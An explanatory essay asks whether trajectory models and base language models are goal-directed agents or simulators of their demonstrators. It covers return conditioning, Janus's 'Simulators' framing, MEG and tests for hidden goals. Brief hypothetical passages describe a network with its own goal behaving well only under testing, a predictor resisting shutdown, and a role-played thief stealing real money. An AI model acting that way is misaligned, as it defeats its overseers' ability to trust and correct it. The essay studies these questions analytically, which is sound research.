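# Are trajectory models goal-directed agents or simulators of their demonstrators?

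## Trajectory models and the question about them

A trajectory model is a neural network that learns to predict recorded runs of behaviour, which show what an agent observed, what it did and, often, what reward followed. The agents can be people playing a video game, robots, or other computer programs. After training, an engineer can also use the network to act, by feeding it the present situation, carrying out the action it predicts, and feeding in the result. Repeating these steps produces a whole run, such as a complete game.

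Training scores the network only on how well it predicts entries in records of other agents' behavior. But when their predictions are used to choose actions, some of these systems control simulated robots and play Atari games fairly well, which looks like pursuing a goal. Researchers disagree about whether the network itself has the goal or only the agents whose records it learned from do. The same disagreement applies to the language models behind chatbots, which start out as trajectory models of text.

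### A run of a game as data

A very small game is enough to define the terms. The board has nine squares, in columns a to c and rows 1 to 3. A piece starts on a1, in the bottom left corner, and the player moves it one square at a time up, down, left or right. The player loses 1 point for each move. Reaching c3, in the opposite corner, earns 10 points and ends the run.

The square the piece stands on is the *state*, the move is the *action*, and the points that follow are the *reward*. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, so a run that reaches c3 in n moves has a return of 10 − n, and the best possible return is 6. The *return-to-go* counts only the rewards from the present step onward. On b1, one square along the best route, it is 7, because it leaves out the point lost on the first move.

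A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected return, usually by letting the learner try actions out. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner uses only a fixed set of recorded runs, without trying actions itself. Whoever or whatever produced those runs is a *demonstrator*, regardless of skill, so even a program that moves at random counts as one.

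Suppose the records contain ten visits to b1, the middle of the bottom row. In six of them, the player moved left, back to the start, and took nine moves in all to get from b1 to c3. In three, the player moved up; two of these players then went straight to c3, and the third wandered, taking seven moves in all. In the last, the player moved right and then went straight to c3.

The simplest way to use such records is *behaviour cloning*, which only trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions. On b1 the cloned policy moves left with probability 0.6, up with 0.3 and right with 0.1, so its most likely action is the demonstrators' most common mistake. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the method to Pomerleau and notes that its performance depends entirely on the quality of the data. The ten records show that moving left wastes points, and offline reinforcement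 learning tries to use that information.

### How the Decision Transformer works

Most offline methods estimate the return each action leads to and favour actions with high estimates. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead predicts actions without estimating their returns. Its model is behaviour cloning with one extra input, the return-to-go.

They write each run as a sequence of tokens (the units a sequence model reads), three for every step, in the order return-to-go, state, action. The best run on the board might look like this:

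6, a1, right, 7, b1, up, 8, b2, right, 9, c2, up

A program computes the numbers after a run is over. For each step, it adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the run and writes the sum in front of the state. Chen and colleagues use this sum instead of the raw reward because they want to steer the model by future rewards rather than rewards already received.

A transformer, the type of network that most language models use, then processes the last K steps of the sequence. K was 20 for the simulated walking robots and 30 or 50 for the Atari games. A mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, so the network cannot look up the answer. At each state token it outputs a probability for every action, and training lowers the loss

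$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\log p(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

where $\hat R$ is the return-to-go, $s$ the state and $a$ the action. (For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, squared error takes the place of the logarithm.) Only actions appear in the loss. The network earns nothing for predicting that "up" leads from b1 to b2, or for predicting what return will follow. Chen and colleagues report that training it to predict states and returns as well did not improve performance.

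What does the extra input change? Ignoring the earlier part of the run, the prediction that minimises the loss follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid s, \hat R) \propto p(a \mid s)\; p(\hat R \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is the cloned policy. The second is how often each action went on to earn the return in question. On b1 with a return-to-go of 7, "up" gets 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, "right" gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and "left" gets 0.6 × 0 = 0. Rescaled to sum to one, the probabilities are two thirds for up, one third for right and zero for left, so the rule avoids the players' most common mistake. However, the calculation doesn't rank the actions. With a return-to-go of 1, the same rule always moves left, since only the players who went left finished with 1.

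This is *return conditioning*, which means choosing actions by predicting what demonstrators did in runs that went on to earn a given return. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) places it in a wider family of conditional imitation methods, which treat recorded actions as demonstrations of whatever outcome followed. The player who wandered from b1 showed exactly how to earn 3 points, even though the run was a poor demonstration of reaching c3 quickly. The outcome can also be a place, so a player who reaches a3 by mistake has still shown how to get there. If the model receives no outcome, the method is behaviour cloning.

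At test time there is no finished run whose rewards can be summed, so the user fills the slot with a number called the *target return*. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) uses separate symbols for the target return and the return computed in training, which helps avoid confusing the result a user requests with one a run achieved. After each move, the program subtracts the reward received and feeds in the remainder. With a target of 6, the first three steps can go as follows.

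| Step | Target return | Square | Action | Reward | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a1 | right | −1 | 6 − (−1) = 7 |
| 2 | 7 | b1 | up | −1 | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| 3 | 8 | b2 | right | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |

A fourth move, up into c3, earns 10 − 1 = 9 and brings the target to 0. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the target to a remaining budget. The comparison is apt, except that here the penalty for each move raises the budget. The program takes one action at a time from the model and supplies a new input after each move, so the loop requires no plan for the whole run.

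The subtraction does not account for whether the target is still reachable. Suppose an imperfectly trained network moves left at step 2. The piece is then back on a1 with a target of 8, but no run from a1 can earn more than 6. The network must predict an action for a combination of position and target that appears in no record. Users can create the same problem at the start by choosing an unreachable target. For their Atari games, Chen and colleagues set the target at roughly the highest return in the data or at five times that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that a target that is too high or too low generally hurts performance.

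Much of the architecture is optional. Wang and colleagues take the return out of the token sequence and mix it into the state, which shortens the sequence by a third. Emmons and colleagues replace the transformer with a small feedforward network and get competitive results. So if return conditioning produces something like a goal, the transformer is probably not the reason.

### Searching instead of asking, and imitating without a target

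The Trajectory Transformer gets high returns in another way, by searching over predicted futures. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained it to predict the whole record, including states, rewards and returns-to-go, so it can predict how a run would continue before any move is made. They choose moves with beam search, a procedure from language processing that extends several partial sequences at once and keeps a fixed number of the best. Beam search normally keeps the most probable sequences, but Janner and colleagues kept those with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted return-to-go. From b1, the search would generate some futures that pass through a1 and others that pass through b2, drop the long detours, make the first move of the best remaining future, and start again from the new square. With ordinary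 beam search, the same network imitates its data. The pursuit of reward therefore comes from the search code written around the network, while the network supplies the forecasts.

Gato, a system from the AI company DeepMind, does not use a target return, except in one robotics test. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, chat and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The training loss covers only actions and text. According to DeepMind's summary of the same name (2022), the operator supplies a prompt, such as a demonstration of the task, then the first observation, and the network produces an action one token at a time. The control data were filtered before training to include only runs that reached at least 80% of an expert's return. On the nine-square board, this would mean discarding the games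 of players who doubled back and training the network to imitate the rest.

### Text as a trajectory

A language model is a probability distribution over the next token given all the tokens before it. It can be read as a trajectory model in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the writer is the demonstrator. Bista makes the reverse analogy, treating a trajectory as a sentence and the desired return as a prompt.

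Language models fit this description closely, with a few differences. In a dialogue or a story, some words describe or express one person's actions, and others give other people's replies or events in the world. A language model learns to predict all of them, so it resembles the Trajectory Transformer more than the Decision Transformer. Text also seldom comes with a reward, though it sometimes has a rough equivalent. A five-star rating at the top of a review plays much the same role for the words below it as a return-to-go does for the actions that follow. The comparison applies most directly to a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text.

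Training data contain what people wrote but not their reasons for writing it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a good predictor will still infer something about the writer, because a writer's beliefs and aims constrain what comes next. Andreas tested a simplified version of this idea with an invented encyclopedia. One third of its writers believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions from one unnamed writer. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and sampled new ones from it.

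Of the sampled articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with an author who believed everything. A network that blended its authors would have mixed their propositions in every article. By the fifth token, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average over A articles, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time.

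Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next, but that it can act like a particular author given the right internal state. The experiment is clean evidence that a predictor can work out whose record it is continuing, but weaker evidence about goals, because these authors only list their beliefs and are not trying to bring anything about.

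### Three hypotheses

Consider again the piece that went right, up, right, up. At least three accounts of the system behind it fit those four moves.

Under the *copying* hypothesis, the system reproduces what demonstrators did in the same or similar situations. The target return determines whose moves it reproduces. Any skill it shows comes from the players who made the data, and it would have little to guide it on a board unlike theirs.

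According to the *simulation* hypothesis, the network has a general rule for how runs of this kind unfold, and uses it to produce whatever process fits the input. A target of 6 fits a competent player heading for c3, and a target of 0 fits one who doubles back. The competent player may really be seeking the corner, and might even find it on a board that appears in no record. But it is the simulated player rather than the network that seeks the corner, and a different input produces a different player.

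On the *own-goal* hypothesis, the network itself selects moves because of what they lead to, and the outcome it selects for stays the same when the input changes. Such a network would still have to predict the records well, since training penalizes bad predictions. Its goal could therefore show only where pursuing it also predicts the records well, or on inputs that training did not cover.

The three can be hard to separate in practice. Copying gradually becomes simulation as the network generalises further from its records. The answer can also depend on what we count as the system. For example, the Trajectory Transformer together with its beam search selects moves for their predicted reward, even if the network inside it only simulates.

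The answer matters for safety. If the goals in a system's behaviour come from its input, developers can hope to control it through the training data and the prompt, and the main danger is an input that makes it simulate a harmful agent. If the network has a goal of its own, a new prompt won't change that goal, and good behaviour during testing may show only that the goal and the prediction task have so far led to the same behaviour.

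## What it means to call a predictive model a simulator

"Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus posted on LessWrong in September 2022, gave the simulation hypothesis its name and its best-known defence. The essay is about GPT, Janus's name for any transformer that predicts the next token of text, and chiefly about base models. Most earlier theory about advanced AI assumed a system built around a goal. Janus had generated a great deal of text with OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that the model fitted this assumption badly. GPT-3 could produce a character who made plans and defended them, but a small change in the prompt would produce a character with the opposite plans, and either character could vanish when the scene changed.

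### What training rewards

Janus's argument begins with the loss, which depends only on the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. If demonstrators choose action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and the network predicts it with probability $q(a)$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$$

and it is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. On square b1 of the nine-square board, a network that matches the recorded players (0.6 left, 0.3 up, 0.1 right) has an average loss of 0.90. Suppose another network plays better, putting 0.8 on up and 0.1 on each of the other moves. Its average loss is 1.68, because it gave so little probability to what most players did. The better player is the worse predictor.

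During training, the network's predictions don't affect its later inputs. If the recorded player on b1 moved left, the next input is a1, even if the network predicted with certainty that the player would move up. The network's outputs therefore can't lead to an easier or harder position later, and each prediction is scored on its own. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine what it observes next, and an action gets credit for what follows.

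*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training on human-written text "consequence-blind" because the model's actions have no causal influence on the data. The network may still compute things for the sake of later tokens. Later positions in a transformer can use computation done at earlier ones, so training favours doing some of it in advance. For example, a network might settle on a rhyme several words before it is due. But it has no incentive to skew its current prediction to make the rest of the text easier to predict.

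This applies only to predicting recorded data. When developers turn a base model into an assistant, they often reward whole answers, so training can reinforce a token for what it leads to. Evan R. Murphy and co-authors expect models trained this way to be less short-sighted.

Text on the internet comes from people with incompatible aims, most of whom pursue them imperfectly, and it includes many tokens that nobody's aim explains, such as the year in a timestamp. Training a network to predict all of this text doesn't push it towards or against any one of those aims. For example, more training makes the network better at predicting both shrewd negotiators and hopeless ones. Janus calls this training pressure orthogonal to the goals of the agents in the data.

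### The rule and what runs on it

In Janus's terms, a *simulator* is a model that has learned to predict its data and that someone runs by feeding its outputs back in as input. A *simulacrum* is whatever process the run produces, such as a character, a conversation between several characters, or a page of football results.

The distinction comes from physics. The laws of physics govern a student sitting an exam, but nobody blames those laws for a wrong answer, since another student gets the question right under the same laws. Knowledge and aims belong to the students. Janus argues that a bad exam answer from GPT may likewise show only that the prompt set up a bad student, so it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT can't answer the question or believes the answer it produced.

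From here Janus reaches the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which says that a model whose own objective is prediction can simulate an agent with any objective and any degree of skill within the model's power. The simulated agent can be much less skilled than the model's power allows, and a network that predicts chess games well must be able to play like a beginner. Janus derives the thesis from an older one, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, plus the assumption that predicting agents is possible in principle. The thesis also depends on the network having actually learned to do what the training rewards, rather than to pursue some other goal.

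The thesis concerns what a predictor *can* simulate. It leaves open which agent a given prompt will produce, and how faithfully.

The physics analogy is weaker when it comes to where knowledge is stored. A real student's knowledge of chemistry is in the student, not in the laws of physics. With GPT, most of a simulated student's chemistry is in the weights, which are supposed to correspond to the laws, and the prompt may contribute little more than the word "exam". The network also needs a lot of knowledge about people, because a page of text leaves out nearly everything its writer was thinking and the network has to infer it. Janus acknowledges that laws and configurations play different roles in the two cases. So the split between rule and character describes behaviour well, but it explains little about how the weights are organised.

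Calling a network a "simulator" is defensible as a claim about its outputs, meaning that token by token, the text develops roughly as a text of that kind would. The network may find each token by whatever method works, but the word can also mislead by suggesting that it replays the writer's thinking step by step. For example, some web pages print a text's hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the text and practically impossible to reverse, and then the text itself. The writer had the text all along and pasted the two in that order. To predict the text from the code, a network would have to reverse the hash function, which the writer never did, so replaying the writer's thoughts would not help.

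A simulator's aim and competence depend on its input, which distinguishes it from other programs that produce moves one after another. Suppose a weak player has reached a chess position after twenty clumsy moves. A network trained to predict human games should carry on clumsily from there. AlphaZero, the board-game program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, will try to win from that position, as it would from any other.

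### How a prompt settles on a character

Andreas also gives a formal version of the argument that a good predictor will infer something about the writer. Suppose that each writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ on the basis of them, and then produces an utterance $U$. The training data contain only the utterances, whose distribution is

$$p(U)=\sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D)\;p(I\mid B,D)\;p(U\mid I)$$

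Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the hidden terms $B$, $D$ and $I$, and that these representations affect what the models generate.

Andreas also cites an experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the experimenters fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote glowing or scathing reviews accordingly. In another experiment, Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of a laboratory procedure so that the model represented a beaker as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

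Andreas stresses that these cases are narrow. Disliking a pair of trousers is much simpler than pursuing a plan. Andreas also notes that planning programs typically search through branching possibilities for as long as the problem requires, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation per token. Writing out intermediate steps partly overcomes this limit, but a network might still represent accurately what a character wants and fail to work out what the character would do about it.

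In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply Janus's vocabulary to chatbots. They adopt it directly, so the paper elaborates the idea but doesn't independently support it. They first describe a chatbot as playing a role, then correct that description because an actor usually studies one part in advance. A language model is closer to an improviser who hasn't settled on a part. At each moment, its output reflects a *superposition*, a probability distribution over all the characters who fit the text so far.

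Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot plays the one with the secret, and after the last question the user gives up and asks what the object was. If the user then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. Unless the chatbot had recorded an object in hidden notes, none was fixed at the start, and each answer only narrowed the set of candidates. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work in the same way. A few lines of dialogue rule out some characters and leave many others, and what the chatbot writes next rules out more.

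Regenerating an answer also helps distinguish kinds of falsehood. An answer the model is making up tends to change between attempts, while a sincere character's outdated answer tends to stay the same. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final would keep naming France as champions. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but its answers should vary with what the listener knows.

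Shanahan and colleagues state categorically that the simulator itself has no agency, beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions" of them. This follows from how they set up the framework, and they report no test of it. They are writing about base models, and allow that the line between simulator and simulacrum may start to break down once reinforcement learning has altered the network. They don't find the simulator's lack of goals especially reassuring, because a chatbot playing a thief can steal real money if it has access to a bank account.

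### Clones, oracles and tools

Strictly speaking, training a base model is behaviour cloning. Janus avoids the term because it suggests a copy of one demonstrator with at most that demonstrator's skill. GPT will often sensibly continue a prompt about a person and a predicament that nobody has written about, because it has learned how the parts of such descriptions combine. Janus also cites Decision Transformers trained on random play as proof that a predictor can outdo its demonstrators, though whether they prove this depends on how much of the improvement comes from conditioning on a target return. Since GPT predicts other speakers and events along with one person's actions, it clones something more like a whole scene.

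In the theoretical literature on AI, an *oracle* is a system that tries to give true answers. Andreas discusses a test that distinguishes an oracle from a simulator. Lin and colleagues collected questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong, many of them about urban legends. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, a language model answered about 38% truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%. When the prompt opened with conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions. An oracle might give wrong answers through ignorance, but conspiracy theories in the prompt should not make its answers less truthful. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were less truthful than smaller ones, which makes sense if they had become better at predicting what people usually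 say.

A *tool*, such as a route planner, does one job on request, but a base model given the line "Write a poem about trees" may well continue with more exercises, as if the line came from a worksheet. The user can get a poem by arranging the text so that a poem is the natural continuation. A simulator can produce oracles, tools and agents when given suitable input, so Janus thinks none of these labels fits the simulator itself.

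### Is there a player behind the roles?

Perhaps GPT is an agent after all, but one with an unusual preference. Janus attributes this thought to the essayist Gwern, who had said that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing lots of roles. (Janus later reported, after talking to Gwern, that his view was subtler, and closer to treating physics as an agent that minimises a quantity called free energy.)

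Janus replies that if GPT were an agent that valued correct prediction, we should expect it to want text to be easier to predict, and to steer conversations towards dull, repetitive passages when it could. We should also expect it to try to improve itself and to resist being switched off, since a model that isn't running can't predict anything. Next-token training provides no incentive for any of this, and Janus had seen no sign of it in GPT.

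The part about easier text is a fair test because some systems do something similar. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another is trained to tell them apart from real ones. Janus mentions one that drew anime characters and always posed them with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and the image-making network could avoid being penalized for them by never showing any. It could do this because it produced the images being judged, whereas a language model in training doesn't control which text it has to predict next.

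The reply works fairly well against an agent that cares how its predictions will go in the long run. It is weaker against a player who wants only to get the present word right and doesn't care what follows. Such a player would never steer the text and would not mind being switched off, so it would behave exactly like a simulator. Janus answers that the player is an unnecessary extra, like an agent behind the laws of physics who wants them to hold. This seems right, but it shows that the hypothesis of such a player is unnecessary, not that it is false. The player wouldn't be goal-directed anyway, if being goal-directed means choosing actions for their effect on some outcome.

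A more serious gap exists between what training rewards and what a network turns out to be. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a short-sighted training goal doesn't guarantee short-sighted computation or behaviour. The own-goal hypothesis therefore remains possible, because the loss does nothing to remove a preference that never made the network's predictions worse. Janus concedes this and adds that there would then be no special reason to expect the preference to be about predicting text.

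Observation can't easily settle the matter either. If a chatbot started steering its conversations towards predictable text, it might be simulating a character who likes predictable text. A commenter on *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* knows of no established way to tell a model's own behaviour from behaviour it is simulating, but suggests looking for something like an attractor, a behaviour that results from a surprisingly wide range of prompts. That would at least be the right sort of evidence that the behaviour is the model's own, since a simulacrum should depend on the prompt that produced it.

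The reply also assumes that predicting is separate from acting, which is true in training but not in use. In *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) object that text from language models does affect the world, including the internet text that such models encounter later. They compare the models to organisms as described by active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an animal can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true. They argue that the main thing GPT lacks is the ability to perceive the effects of its actions. In *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit gives reasons why models might gain this ability, and lists a drive to minimise prediction error as one possible consequence. Janus treats the absence of roughly this behaviour as evidence against the role-player, so the reply holds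 for a model trained once on human text but might fail for one that keeps learning from the results of its own actions.

### Agent simulators

The simulator vocabulary can also describe systems that move robots and play games. Joseph Bloom's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023) introduces the term *agent simulator* for a trajectory model trained on the behaviour of other agents. DeepMind presented Gato as a generalist agent, but Bloom calls it a "Generalist Agent Simulator" and argues that Gato isn't an agent unless GPT-4 is one.

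Agent simulators usually predict only actions, which is less than GPT predicts, but Bloom sees an advantage in them for research. In a small grid world, the experimenter knows what the demonstrators were trying to do, since they were often programs trained on a known reward, and reaching the target takes a series of coordinated choices. The experimenter can therefore check how faithfully the model reproduces an agent with a known goal, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the text on the internet. Bloom's model, for example, learned from a single trained program recorded at two levels of randomness.

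The label "simulator" suits Gato across tasks, because the same weights stack blocks after one prompt and play an Atari game after a different one, and no single goal explains both. The case is weaker within a task. DeepMind filtered out the weaker control runs, so the data for any one game show competent players trying to score. The prompt identifies the game, but there are hardly any bad players for Gato to simulate, so it is hard to tell whether Gato is simulating a player who wants points or is itself pursuing points in that game.

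### One expert, and the weather

The difficulty is greatest when all the data come from one expert. Suppose every record on the nine-square board shows the same player going right, up, right, up to c3. The data then lack the variety of aims that Janus relied on. The model lowers its loss by playing more like the expert, which generally earns more points, so training pushes it almost directly toward the expert's goal. Janus leaves open whether simulators and reward-seeking agents converge in cases like this.

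They needn't converge completely. Going up first is just as short a route to c3, so an agent whose only goal was points would have no reason to prefer either opening move. A predictor has to go right, because dividing its probability equally between the two moves would raise its loss on the first move from 0 to 0.69, even though it would still earn 6 points in every game. A network trained on one expert therefore learns the expert's habits along with the expert's aims, and reproducing the pointless habits shows that it was trained to predict.

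A test can rule out memorised habits, but it is hard to find one that distinguishes a simulator of the expert from an agent with its own goal. If an experimenter blocks the square above b1, a network that has only memorised moves will get stuck, while a network that simulates the expert and one that has its own goal of reaching c3 will both go round by c1. With varied data, the experimenter could ask for a different character and see whether the aim changed, but this data has only one expert. A commenter on *Decision transformer tool AIs are secret agent AIs* takes a middle position. In the commenter's view, a model fitted to recorded runs is somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate a goal-directed agent to predict well. It is less goal-directed than a model trained by reinforcing its own attempts, because its main task is to cover all the possibilities. With a single expert there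 are few possibilities to cover, so the difference shrinks. Whether "simulator" is an informative description therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

At the other extreme, a weather model such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then takes its own prediction as the next input and continues for days. The network has a learned rule, and a storm that forms in the forecast is a simulacrum in Janus's sense, but neither the network nor the storm is an agent with goals.

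Learning to predict a process and running the prediction forward doesn't by itself put a goal into the output, as weather models show, so the agents in GPT's output must come partly from the agents in its data. Weather models are a weaker guide to how learning to predict agents affects a network. To predict a chess master well, a network has to find the moves a master would find, and it may develop machinery for choosing moves by their results, which forecasting a storm doesn't require.

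## What it means to call a system goal-directed, and tests for it

A network that predicts a chess master's moves well will win games, and in a weak sense that makes winning its goal. Philosophers and computer scientists also use "goal-directed" in stronger senses, and a trajectory model can be goal-directed in the weak sense but not in the stronger ones.

### Three senses of having a goal

The weak sense comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He calls this way of explaining behaviour the *intentional stance*. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is usually to assume that it wants to win, and for Dennett that is enough to attribute the goal to it.

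*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time. Choosing right then gets the cheese with probability 0.3, and choosing left with probability 0.7. A mouse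 that was going right to get the cheese should switch to left once it has played enough rounds to learn that the ice has changed. A clockwork mouse built to go right will keep going right, even though the two mice behaved identically before the ice changed.

By this standard a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if the heater had started to cool the air. The thermostat and its design process together do qualify, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the air. Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Such a policy is fixed after training and would adapt only if retrained, so they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy alone.

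A trajectory model's weights are also fixed, but its input includes the recent history, so it could choose differently after a history in which "up" kept moving the piece to the right. Adaptation also comes in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, borrows a ranking from Dennett in which systems adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. It tentatively puts language models in the last and highest group, since a user can teach them things in the prompt.

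In the strongest sense, a system has a goal if it contains a representation of some outcome and that representation drives its choices. If an experimenter found what represents c3 as the destination in such a network and changed it to a3, the piece should head for a3. A network that searches through plans and scores them against such a representation would have a goal in this sense, though a network might also represent a goal without searching.

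A goal represented inside the network could be the model's own or that of a player it is simulating. To tell which, the experimenter would also have to check whether the represented goal changes when the prompt calls for a different player.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea with a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

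The goal takes the form of a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so the prediction has to allow for every level of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that does that well, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

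$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s])}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s])}$$

At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β rises it picks the best action more and more reliably. (When there are several decisions in a row, a quantity that also allows for later choices replaces the expected utility.) The score of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

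where |A| is the number of available actions, and the average runs over the situations and actions that π itself produces.

Take another mouse, this time without ice, that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction also gives probability 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=0.8,\qquad \beta=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

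The average log-probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they consider such consistent failure unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

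They also tested the measure on a small grid where a piece has to reach a corner without going over a cliff. The score for the intended goal fell as they mixed more random moves into the policy. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the policy was optimal each time. More policies reach an easy goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy is directed at it.

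Some high scores are trivial, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards performing exactly those actions. The measure is therefore more informative when applied to a system's effects on the world than to its actions. MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative about a language model if applied to the model's own text.

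The choice of outcome matters even more for a system that takes instructions. Suppose a network steers the mouse towards the cheese when the prompt asks for cheese and away from it when the prompt asks for the opposite, and the two prompts are equally common. If utility depends only on the cheese, no β does better than β = 0, so the score is 0. If utility can also depend on the prompt, so that doing what it asks is worth +1, the score is 0.69. We can therefore describe the same network as having no goal or as being perfectly obedient, and the score doesn't distinguish an obedient agent from a simulator that can produce both cheese-seeking and cheese-avoiding mice.

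### Why a perfect copy gets the same score

The formula for MEG contains the policy, the environment and the utility function, but nothing about how the system chooses its actions. If a network goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 only because the mouse in its records did, it gets the same score as the mouse, 0.19. A handwritten table of the same probabilities would also score 0.19.

Better training makes this problem worse because it brings the network's score closer to the scores of any goal-seekers in the data. When the scores match, we learn that the training worked, but not why the network picks its actions.

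An imperfect copy can score quite differently from the original, but the difference isn't very informative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies may differ in their opening move and spend the rest of the run in different states, so the gap in their scores comes mostly from the states they reached.

Experimenters must therefore examine how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with the kind of intervention Kenton and colleagues use. A true goal should still predict the system's behaviour when conditions change, whereas a spurious one may fit only the old conditions.

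### Tests that can separate the hypotheses

The table lists four such tests and the results we should expect under each hypothesis. The last column assumes that the network's own goal is to do well at the task.

| Test | Copying | Simulation | Own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the actions do | Makes the old moves | Adapts as well as the simulated player would | Adapts as well as it can |
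| Put poor play in the history | Continues as similar recorded games did | Goes on playing poorly | Goes back to playing well |
| Reverse the prompt | Copies other demonstrators, if there are any | Pursues the opposite outcome, even in new situations | Obeys where training required it, and otherwise keeps its goal |
| Try many unrelated prompts | Shows only aims common in the records | Shows only aims that fit the prompts | Keeps favouring the same outcome |

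**Changing the consequences.** Like the blocked square above b1, this test exposes copying but may not separate a simulated expert from a network with its own goal. An experimenter can improve it by choosing a change that the demonstrators would have handled badly. Suppose human players typically need ten moves to get used to swapped controls, but the network has enough information to work them out after two. A faithful simulator of those players should still make mistakes for about ten moves, while a network with its own goal of reaching c3 should adapt as soon as it can.

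In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that we can understand large language models as predictors, and get useful work from them by carefully choosing what they condition on. In a follow-up, *Agents vs. Predictors*, Hubinger asks how we could tell such a predictor from an agent. One simple test, which he credits to Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez, is to fill the prompt with examples of the model acting badly. An agent should still act well, since its past mistakes don't change its goals, but a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad agent and keep acting badly.

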